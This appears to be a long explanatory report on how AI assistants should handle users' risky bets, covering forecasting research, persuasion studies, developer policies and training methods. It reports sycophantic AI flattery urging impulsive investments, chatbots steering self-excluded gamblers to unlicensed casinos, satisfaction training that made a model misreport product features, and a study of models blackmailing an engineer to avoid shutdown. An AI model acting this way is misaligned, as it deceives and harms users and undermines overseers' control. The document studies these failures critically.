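*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could improve people's forecasts. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to predict six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea the following month. Some participants could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot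 that gave no forecasts.

Errors were 24% smaller than the control group's for people with the good assistant and 28% smaller for people with the overconfident one. The difference between these two results was not statistically significant. Yet the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast for arrivals by sea was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant's.

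One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. Many participants seem to have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price and entered numbers that were far too low, so the overconfident assistant's high forecasts made their answers more accurate. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the original analysis.

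Even a poor assistant may help if talking to it makes people think harder or consider a range of numbers. The experiment can't show that people with an assistant do better than people alone, because every participant had one. It also measured only accuracy, and the participants had no bets of their own to defend.

A well-calibrated probability may not be enough to improve users' decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game played by 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. They won or lost 12 pence depending on whether they were right.

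In the three main groups, the AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw. In two groups, red was nearly always more likely when both the player and the AI were more confident in it. In the third, this relationship often failed, so players found it harder to learn when to trust the AI over themselves. After a poor first guess, players in the first two groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third. The contract buyer faces a similar problem if an assistant gives her a forecast of 55%. Even if its forecasts are well calibrated, she has to know whether it is better informed than she is about this bill.

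### Advice that states its uncertainty

An assistant can probably express uncertainty without making users ignore its advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had participants make predictions, mostly about sports, and then showed them an adviser's best guess. Some participants also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, though in some of these the difference was small enough to be chance. The typical increase was about 3 percentage points.

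The range was just as persuasive when the advice was bad. In one study, the adviser's guesses were random and participants' own predictions were more accurate. Participants still chose the adviser's guess for 35% of predictions when it came with a range, compared with 31% when it didn't, so the range made their final predictions worse. They were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, since in another study they followed good advice 8 percentage points more often than random advice.

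Showing people an adviser's past results made them more likely to follow the advice in one study and less likely in two others. Users who see an assistant's forecasting record therefore won't necessarily trust it the right amount.

A range had the largest effect on people whose own prediction lay outside it. If the assistant tells the contract buyer that the bill's chance is between 35% and 50%, her own estimate of 80% is far outside that range, so the range might influence her more than a single number would. This is a reason for the assistant to estimate the range carefully.

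### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

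The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A model trying to make as many points as possible probably runs out of accurate ones. An assistant trained to talk users out of bets might therefore start giving long lists of statistics, some of them wrong.

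*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. People hardly noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. People also gave an average of 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did.

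These experiments measured opinions and donations. They show that a model can change minds, but not whether the new opinions were better supported. The 2025 experiment used a politically balanced set of positions, so the models argued for many views that can't all be right. Similarly, a model that can argue the contract buyer down from 80% to 40% might also argue another user up from 40% to 80%, so a developer would learn very little about the bill from the model's success. To find out whether the advice was good, the developer would have to compare many users' estimates with what happened, and compare their finances with those of similar users who did not get the advice.

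User satisfaction can't replace that comparison. In the 2026 experiments, people associated inaccurate claims as strongly as accurate ones with having learned a lot. So a user may thank an assistant for talking her out of a bet that would have paid off.

### One remark in a private conversation

A single remark about forecasters is probably much less persuasive than these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the main 2026 experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The 2025 experiment is a closer comparison because some participants only read a 200-word message. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points. A change of that size would bring the contract buyer from 80%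 to 73%, although an opinion score is not a probability, and the bet would still be worthwhile until her estimate fell to about 42%. If one remark does stop her, she may have sensed disapproval without changing her estimate.

The effect may also fade before the user acts. In the 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. This hardly matters for the contract buyer, who could place her order within minutes, although she could also place it tomorrow. The day trader may think about resigning for weeks, and the pension saver can reconsider every year, so they need reasons they will remember and can check again.

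Participants in these experiments also differ from the three users, because they were paid to take part and most had no plan that depended on the answer. Someone who has already decided to resign may resist a warning more strongly, or may listen more closely because so much is at stake. Users have also chosen the assistant and may have relied on it for months, so even a brief remark from it could influence them more than a stranger's would. We can't tell from the experiments which of these effects is larger.

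Accuracy matters more when a warning is given in private. A regulator can check the loss percentage on a trading firm's website, and researchers can audit how the firm displays it. When an assistant tells a user that 97% of day traders lose money, nobody else sees the claim, and the 2026 results suggest that the user is unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

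## When should the assistant raise the argument, and when should it help with the bet?

The woman who wants to bet $10,000 on a bill has asked how to place an order. The order is legal and the money is hers. An assistant can explain how to place it, tell her why she might regret it, or refuse to help until she reconsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to look after users' wellbeing and respect their choices, and in her case these aims conflict.

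### What the developers ask for

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request. If someone chooses a legal but dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern, but the decision is theirs. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures.

Under its constitution, Claude should treat each reply as a policy by imagining everyone who sends nearly the same message and choosing the reply that would be best for the group. Anthropic applies this mostly to requests that could help someone hurt others, but it works for bets too. The median prediction-market user in one study lost 8% of the money bet, which would be $1.60 on a $20 order. If a warning persuaded one reader in twenty to hold off, it would save an average of 8 cents per reader, which is less than a minute of most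 people's time is worth. On a $10,000 order, the same warning would save an average of $40 per reader, so it is worth including even if most readers ignore it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines the assistant's role as supporting users in running their own lives, not making decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks what has changed, while the disapproved one answers yes and tells the user to move on.

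In another example, which is closer to a bet, a user asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" In the approved reply, the assistant says that it can't give direct financial advice and that broad index funds suit most people better. It then offers to go over the case for and against the stock, or to discuss what drew the user to it. OpenAI rejects a reply that only disclaims expertise and lists things to consider. An assistant makes much the same mistake if it tells the contract buyer only that politics is unpredictable.

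OpenAI also gives the example of a model watching live video, which should stay silent when someone walks away from food on a lit stove, because a warning would be too early, and speak up once dark smoke appears. The example is about physical danger, but the same reasoning suggests that an assistant shouldn't interrupt a user just for being certain when little is at stake.

### Soft and hard paternalism

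Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two forms. **Hard paternalism** overrides a choice even when the person is competent and well informed. **Soft paternalism** interferes only when the choice may not be fully voluntary, for instance because the person is misinformed, under pressure or mentally ill.

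In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from a bridge that is sure to collapse if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide. The contract buyer's bet is like the dangerous bridge, and there is plenty of time to warn her.

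The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that an act is paternalistic when it reflects a low opinion of someone's ability to run their own life. On his account, a lecture can be paternalistic even if the listener remains free to ignore it. Many people would not call a warning paternalistic, because it restricts nobody.

Someone who puts great weight on free choice would want the assistant to answer the question and add nothing unless the user asks. The buyer knows her finances and her tolerance for risk far better than the assistant does, and she may enjoy having money on the outcome. But her choice depends on her 80% estimate. If she doesn't know that people who feel this sure are usually too sure, telling her helps her make the choice she would want to make.

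Others would have the assistant warn everyone, which treats users equally and doesn't require it to guess who is vulnerable. Colin Camerer and colleagues argued similarly in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003) for policies that greatly help people who are making mistakes and burden everyone else very little. A short warning seems to qualify, but people stop reading warnings they see all the time, and those who need one differ in what they need to hear. After its trouble with an over-agreeable model in 2025, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and the same applies to a standard warning.

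Soft paternalists would have the assistant step in only when something seems to have impaired the user's judgement. This rule avoids insulting competent adults, but an assistant sees only text and will often miss the signs. The rule also leaves out most people who lose their savings on a confident forecast, since overconfidence is normal and not a sign of illness.

Feinberg's account can combine these views. He held that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more certain others should be that it is voluntary before they decide not to interfere. Nobody needs to check that a $20 bet is voluntary, but if someone is betting their life savings, it is reasonable to ask whether they understand what could happen, and asking still leaves the decision to them. Soft paternalism can't justify a slanted warning, because its purpose is to make sure the person chooses with accurate information.

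### When assistants encouraged the bet

The best-known case of an assistant supporting users' plans too readily is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged "impulsive actions". OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

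Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in a small trial liked the model, though, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It chose to go ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Futurism, thought the company hadn't understood the extent of the problem until people complained on social media.

Some of the complaints were about bets. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a Reddit post by a user who had pitched ChatGPT a joke product, excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a more serious report, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. These cases show that an assistant could recommend a large investment without asking any questions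 about it, though not how common such replies were, since people post the most striking ones they get. Asking the Reddit user who would buy the product would have been enough, without a lecture on forecasting.

In September 2025, a journalist at the technology site CNET tested how chatbots handle a more vulnerable user. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, mentioned a gambling problem in his next question, and then asked for betting advice again. Both gave him tips without acknowledging the problem, according to a summary in Freeman News' *CNET* (2025). Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane University, suggested that the repeated requests for tips had outweighed the single mention of the problem. Her explanation is plausible, but the test was too small to confirm it.

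OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with the GPT-5 models that were current when CNET ran its test, but similar failures continued in 2026. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports tests of seven chatbots in ten European countries. When asked in Britain for casinos "not on Gamstop", the national scheme through which people can block themselves from every licensed gambling site, all seven named sites that might get around the block. Across all countries and prompts, three-quarters of replies recommended unlicensed sites. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any.

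Some of the replies contained warnings, but these did little to make the replies safer. ChatGPT listed casinos outside the British scheme while telling players to do their own safety checks. CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026) reports that only two of five chatbots tested in Britain told users where to get help, and that Meta AI called the scheme's restrictions "a real pain". In October, *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (2026) reported that all ten assistants tested named casinos without a Dutch licence, and that three implied the casinos were legal or approved by the regulator.

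In the British case, respect for choice and concern for wellbeing both favour declining to name casinos outside the scheme and explaining where to get help. People join the scheme when they are thinking clearly, to restrain themselves later, so an assistant that helps them get around it overrides a decision they made about their own lives. Some people who ask for these casinos may only want bigger bonuses, but a large share have probably excluded themselves, so this reply is the better policy for everyone who asks.

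### What should change the reply

The share of a person's wealth at stake matters more than the amount, so when the sum is large, the assistant should ask what losing it would mean. Debt can make an otherwise affordable bet dangerous. Someone with $20,000 in savings and $18,000 in credit card debt has a net wealth of $2,000, so a $10,000 stake is five times that. Borrowing to bet also raises the break-even point. If the contract buyer borrowed the $10,000 for four months at 24% a year, the interest would be about $800, or 3.2 cents for each of her 25,000 contracts. With a 2-cent fee, she would need a 45% chance of winning instead of 42%. If the bill then failed, her contracts would be worthless and she would owe $10,800.

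A bet the user can undo needs less discussion. The contract buyer can usually sell before the deadline, though perhaps at a loss, and the pension saver can restart contributions next year. The assistant can help the day trader at once with the reversible parts of his plan, such as working out how long his savings would last, but it should raise its doubts before helping him write a resignation letter.

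Signs of addiction matter whatever the stake. PolitiFact, citing the gambling researcher Jeffrey Derevensky, explains that compulsion, rather than the amount lost, separates problem gambling from recreation. People with a problem exceed the limits they set for themselves, seem preoccupied with betting, or change their behaviour dramatically. A user making a twentieth $20 bet of the night may well have a problem, even though a wealthy user who bets $10,000 on a bill once may not.

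When a user shows signs of mania, the assistant should encourage them to wait before acting. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply points out the lack of sleep, encourages rest, and suggests talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, instead of searching for flights. This is soft paternalism, because buying a plane ticket is legal and normally the user's own decision. The assistant should respond the same way if the same user is certain about a share price.

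The assistant should say more when the user has asked for its opinion. If the day trader asks, "Am I making a mistake?", the assistant should answer directly and give its reasons. OpenAI approves of telling the user with the troubled relationship that only they can decide, but that reply would be evasive here, because the day trader's chance of earning a living from trading is partly a factual question. The contract buyer asked only how to place an order, so the assistant should keep its doubts to a few sentences and answer her question in the same reply.

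The assistant should also make its point only once. If the user replies "I know, I still want to", repeating the point would pressure her without adding information. But the assistant shouldn't pretend that she has persuaded it, as models often do when users push back. It can tell her it still thinks 80% is too high and then explain how to place the order. If she offers a new fact, such as a committee vote that morning, the assistant should reconsider its estimate.

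Who runs the assistant matters because a bookmaker profits when its customers lose, and a broker earns more when its customers trade more. Tech Times UK's *Man Loses $200K on Gambling Apps, Tries to Quit* (2026) covers a Canadian man's lawsuit against two betting companies, Bally Bet and Betano. He alleges that they sent him bonus cash, hockey tickets and promotional messages after he complained about his losses and tried to stop. A company could have an AI assistant write such messages, though this case isn't about AI.

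OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules only partly protect users of a bookmaker's assistant. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the assistant to argue for one side, and users may not realize this. The company can't turn off the rule against encouraging mania. Anthropic lets such companies restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. OpenAI aims to optimize its own replies for users' benefit, not revenue, but a bookmaker may have other aims.

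A company can also profit from a user's caution. A pension company earns fees on the money it manages, so its assistant could cite the unreliability of forecasts to persuade a saver to keep paying in, whether or not that was best for them. The assistant should therefore disclose which company runs it and how that company earns money before it encourages or discourages a bet.

### The law on advice

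In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others about securities for pay. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal newsletters don't have to register. An assistant that tailors its answer to a user's savings is more like an adviser than a newsletter, but it is unclear how courts would treat it. Event contracts fall mainly under derivatives law, which has separate rules for trading advisers.

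European Union law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments, and a firm that gives it must check that the recommendation suits the client. British law regulates advice on the merits of buying a particular investment. Discouraging a purchase can therefore count as advice, just as encouraging one can, so it is not automatically the legally safe option. Explaining a break-even point or quoting a loss rate is generally less likely to count as advice, and these laws don't cover career decisions.

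OpenAI has a similar rule. The assistant should give information on financial matters but not the kind of definitive advice best left to a licensed professional, and it should briefly disclose that it isn't one. This rule permits everything useful in the Acme reply. But a disclaimer doesn't replace the information, and it may not change how the law classifies the rest of the reply.

Sometimes the law on betting matters more to a user than the law on advice. Prem and Kshirsagar explain that betting on an election is illegal in 32 states, including Texas, where it is a criminal misdemeanour. Texas also prohibits anyone from deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage crime, and it is uncertain whether linking a user to a betting site would count. The most useful warning for the bettor in their test was that his bet was illegal, so an assistant that warned him only about forecasting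 would have chosen the wrong caveat.

### An order of steps

For a bet that could do real damage, the assistant can work through four steps.

1. Ask what the user's confidence is based on and what losing would do to them.
2. Give the track record or loss rate that best fits the case, along with the assistant's own estimate and how far to trust it.
3. Suggest a smaller or more reversible version of the bet.
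4. Help with whatever the user decides.

The question comes first because the answer determines which evidence applies to the user. If the contract buyer says she works for the committee handling the bill, the assistant should also ask whether she can legally trade on what she knows.

The assistant can give its estimate in words or as a number. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asked models to express uncertainty in ordinary words unless someone requests a percentage, but context can override this guideline. If a user compares her own 80% with a price of 40 cents, she is already using percentages, so a percentage may suit her even if she hasn't asked for one.

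These steps could feel like an interrogation. The assistant can avoid this by putting them in a single reply and not making its help depend on the answers. OpenAI similarly advises its models to start on the task while asking questions, when possible. If the buyer ignores the question and asks again how to order, the assistant should tell her how.

The assistant can go straight to the fourth step when the bet is small and the user shows no sign of trouble. If the user shows signs of addiction or mania, the assistant should not reach that step in that conversation, because the user may not stand by the decision later.

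### Three bets and how to answer them

The first is the contract buyer's $20 bet. The assistant would reply badly if it explained that political experts barely beat chance, that markets are efficient and that most traders lose, and then urged her to bet responsibly. A good reply might be: "At 40 cents each, $20 buys 50 contracts. They pay $50 if the bill passes by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi's fee would be about 84 cents. To buy them, you search for the bill, choose Yes and enter the number of contracts." She then knows the most she can lose and what she could win, and she can find out for herself whether she is good at forecasting without risking much money.

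Now imagine a user who has $40,000 in savings, owns nothing else and wants to put all of it on the same bill. "Even experts can't predict politics, so I'd advise against this" is a bad reply, because the main problem is the size of the stake and the reply doesn't mention it. "You've clearly done your research, here's how to order" is worse. A better reply would be:

"If the bill fails, you'll have no savings left, and that matters more than whose forecast is right. What is your 80% based on? When political experts have felt 90% sure, they've been right about 70% of the time. My estimate is about 43%, close to the market's 40%, though AI forecasts usually do worse than market prices. If my estimate is right, you'd expect almost no profit after fees. Even if 80% is right, you'd hold back a third of your money under the standard formula for sizing bets. Could you keep this to an amount you could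 lose without missing rent? You can place an order of any size by searching for the bill and choosing Yes."

If the user says they understand and still want to stake everything, the assistant should keep helping. Refusing, as a hard paternalist would recommend, would protect few people because the betting app is easy to use without an assistant. It would also end a conversation in which the user might still agree to a smaller stake. The assistant should make sure the user understands what they could lose, repeat its disagreement in a sentence at most, and answer the remaining questions. If it can place orders itself, it has more responsibility for the result, so it should state the exact amount and ask for confirmation before spending anything.

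The third user writes late at night that he lost the rent money yesterday, that he promised himself last month he would stop, and that he needs a sure winner for tonight's game to get $600 back. The worst reply is a list of betting tips with a reminder to gamble responsibly. Telling him that nobody can predict sports is also a poor reply, because it treats his forecast as the problem and invites him to explain why this game is different.

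A good reply gives no tips or odds and doesn't discuss forecasting: "I'm not going to suggest a bet, because you told me you wanted to stop, and another loss tonight would make the rent harder to pay. I can help you write to your landlord now to ask for more time. You can also block yourself from betting sites, and many banks will block gambling payments if you ask. If you tell me where you live, I'll find a free gambling helpline." The assistant relies on what he has said he wants, and doesn't diagnose him or tell him what kind of person he is.

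The assistant also has to remember this for the rest of the conversation. The chatbots in the CNET test went wrong on the request that followed the mention of a gambling problem. If the man asks ten minutes later who will win the game and says he is only curious, the assistant should still decline to give a pick and bring the conversation back to the rent.

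## How could this behaviour be trained and tested?

A developer who wants an assistant to question a $10,000 bet but not a $20 one has to decide which replies to reward in training. In **reinforcement learning**, a model writes replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can reflect what people like, how well the reply follows written principles, or what later happened. No developer seems to have published training or tests aimed at exactly this behaviour, so the evidence comes from work on shopping assistants, ethical dilemmas, politics and forecasting.

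### Training on people's ratings

People rate a reply about the bill months before anyone knows whether it will pass, so their ratings measure how good the advice looks. What a model learns from these ratings depends on who gives them. The contract buyer would probably prefer a reply that praises her research and tells her how to order. A reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings helped produce OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. A paid rater reading about a stranger risking $10,000 may prefer whichever reply sounds more responsible. A model trained on paid raters' judgments could learn to mention the experts whenever a large sum comes up, though nobody seems to have measured this.

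*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of training that rewards users' immediate satisfaction. An assistant helped shoppers, who could see only prices, choose among three products. When it had no information about the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to separate questions suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the information it had, rather than become confused about the products.

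The model was small and the setting was shopping, so the effect may not be the same size in advice about bets. But an assistant doesn't know whether the bill will pass either, and a confident answer may please people more than "I'm not sure". The training also made paltering more frequent and more harmful. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant truthfully describes a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. An assistant that describes only the failed experts is also paltering, but it misleads the user toward caution.

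### Training on written principles

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training that rewards replies for more closely matching written character traits. One trait is that Claude tries to discuss political topics objectively and fairly. A developer could write a trait for bets, such as "I mention how badly people forecast only when I can explain why that record applies to this bet."

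A principle can cover things that a person rating a single reply can't judge, such as whether the assistant would have said the same to a user betting the other way. But it doesn't supply facts, so a model could follow it and still wrongly state that 97% of everyone who tries day trading loses money, or put the bill's chance of passing at 25% when it is really 55%.

Developers can also turn principles into a **rubric**, a list of specific things that earn or lose points. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reviews research that trains AI agents this way. A rubric gives feedback before the event happens, but it's still unclear how best to write one for forecasting. For the contract buyer, it could give points for looking up the bill's current stage and for asking what her 80% is based on. It would also need to deduct points for doing these things unnecessarily,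 or the model might learn to question the $20 bettor too.

### Training on outcomes

The standard training for models that reason step by step pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a mistake, so models learn to guess with confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the reward to

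*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

Suppose the model states confidence *q* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being correct. The expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by being honest about its confidence. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

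The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it would not work here. It gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. If Damani and colleagues had used it in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have earned an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. An answer that the model knew to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would have earned 0, so the model would have done better by deliberately answering wrongly.

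In the main experiment, a small model answered factual questions using sets of eight paragraphs. Many sets lacked some or all of the information it needed. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy (62.1%, down from 63.0%). The improvement partly carried over to six unfamiliar sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training.

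The formula assumes that someone else chooses the question. If the assistant could choose what to predict, it would earn more for easy predictions. A general remark that it is 97% sure of has an expected reward of 0.94, while an honest 55% forecast about the bill has an expected reward of 0.30. If the developer didn't fix the question, the assistant might learn to answer the contract buyer with a safe statement about traders in general.

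Damani and colleagues used questions that already had answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead applied reinforcement learning to forecasts of real events. They generated yes-or-no questions about the coming days or weeks from news articles published up to a certain date. The model could read only those earlier articles, while a second model used later news to determine each outcome. For each of 5,120 training questions, the model made four forecasts, and training strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four. They could safely use the logarithmic score because the model only had to give the probability of a fixed event.

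Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. The average gap between its probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 points to 10. It also beat a model seven times its size without this training, which scored 0.211. The researchers have an interest in the result because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a platform for generating this kind of training data. They have released the model and the data for others to check.

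An assistant also has to find its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training, with filters to keep out anything published after each question's cutoff date. After training on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions, the model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and it made 2.25 searches per forecast instead of 3.8. Outcome rewards can therefore change how a model researches a question as well as its forecast.

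### Noise and delay

A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a forecast was good. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of rolling a die. The correct forecast for a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets the highest reward. If the bill's true chance of passing is 55%, there is a 45% chance that it fails and an assistant that said 20% outscores one that said 55%.

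Luck averages out over enough questions, but this can take a while. Levy tested this by treating the answers to arithmetic problems as probabilities and rewarding the model according to a random outcome. One training run ended closer to the result of training on exact answers, and another closer to the result of training with no useful feedback. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that a model rewarded for a single outcome may learn reasoning that rationalizes what happened.

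Levy's solution was to use Polymarket prices as the target, since a price is much less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome. This would be a bad choice for an assistant that advises on bets, because a model trained to reproduce prices will tend to tell the contract buyer that 40 cents is about right and could hardly ever recognize a bargain. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

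*AlphaBet* (2026) warns that the training method can also undo the effect of a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes two forecasts of an event with a 70% chance, one of 70% and one of 100%. The 70% forecast has the better Brier score on average, 0.21 against 0.30. But the 100% forecast scores slightly better 70% of the time and much worse 30% of the time. Dividing by the spread makes the small wins count as much as the large losses, so the training pushes the model towards 100%. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the average without dividing.

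The delay before an outcome is known is harder to fix. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores a model's forecasts and rewards the model once the events are over. That would work for a bill with a deadline a few months away. But the pension saver's forecast may take decades to score, and the day trader's result depends on what he does as well as on the market. Outcome rewards can therefore train an assistant's forecasts of near events, but the calibration may not carry over to longer-term forecasts or ones that depend on the user's own actions.

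### A bad target

Developers might prefer to reward the assistant based on what users do, since stopping a risky bet looks like a success. Suppose the bill's true chance of passing is 55% and the contract buyer estimates 80%. Her expected Brier score is 0.55 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.64, or 0.310. The table shows how this score changes with the belief she holds after talking to the assistant, and whether she should then buy at 40 cents with a 2-cent fee.

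| Her belief after the conversation | Expected Brier score | Would she buy? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (unchanged) | 0.310 | Yes, and probably too much |
| 55% (the true chance) | 0.248 | Yes, but less |
| 41% | 0.267 | No |
| 20% | 0.370 | No |

Rewarding the assistant for abandoned bets would encourage it to push her estimate down to 20%, where she is least likely to change her mind again. Her estimate would be less accurate than when she started, and she would miss the chance to buy a contract worth 55 cents for 40. If a betting company instead rewarded its assistant for completed orders, the assistant would have an incentive to raise her estimate above 80%.

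Combining the two goals hardly helps. Suppose a developer rewards the accuracy of the user's belief and adds a small bonus if she drops the bet. A belief of 41% scores only 0.0196 lower on accuracy than a belief of 55%, so with any bonus above 0.02 the assistant earns more reward if she ends up at 41%. The assistant would then learn to lower people's estimates to just below their break-even point.

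Rewarding only the accuracy of her belief would remove that incentive, but the assistant would get the same reward for moving her to 55% with an invented statistic as with a real one. It would be safer to score the assistant's own probability against the outcome and use a rubric to judge how it treats her, including whether its facts are right. Whether she places the order shouldn't affect the reward.

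### Do taught principles carry over?

A model that learns to advise the contract buyer well might still lecture someone who is changing careers. The most relevant evidence on whether such training carries over comes from a very different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown.

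Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with a model that predicts which replies people prefer worked even less well. But when the examples showed the assistant reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues got an equally large improvement by training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma. This took only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. Training on the advice also improved results on a broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution,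 the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

This suggests a developer should train on replies that explain why a loss rate does or doesn't apply to a user, rather than on thousands of brief warnings. The analogy is loose because blackmail is plainly wrong, while the right reply to a bettor depends on a price, a probability and the user's savings. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge they don't fully understand why their methods work.

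A later account from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if training can carry over widely but usually doesn't. A developer can check whether it has carried over by testing the assistant on whole fields left out of the training. For example, an assistant trained on cases about elections and shares should also be tested on cases about careers and pensions.

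### A test with paired prompts

**Paired prompts** are two requests that differ in one feature, so a developer can see whether that feature changes the reply. Four features seem most important for this behaviour.

| Feature | One version | The other version | When different replies are fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sure the bill will pass | Sure it will fail | When the evidence favours one side |
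| Consensus | Most analysts agree with the user | Most analysts disagree | When the analysts have a good record on such questions |
| Stake | $20 | $10,000 | Nearly always |
| Field | A bill before a legislature | Next week's share price | When one is easier to forecast |

Bills priced near 50 cents are best for testing whether the direction of the bet affects the reply, because users on both sides then pay about the same. Replies to the $20 and $10,000 versions should differ, and a developer would have reason to worry if they didn't.

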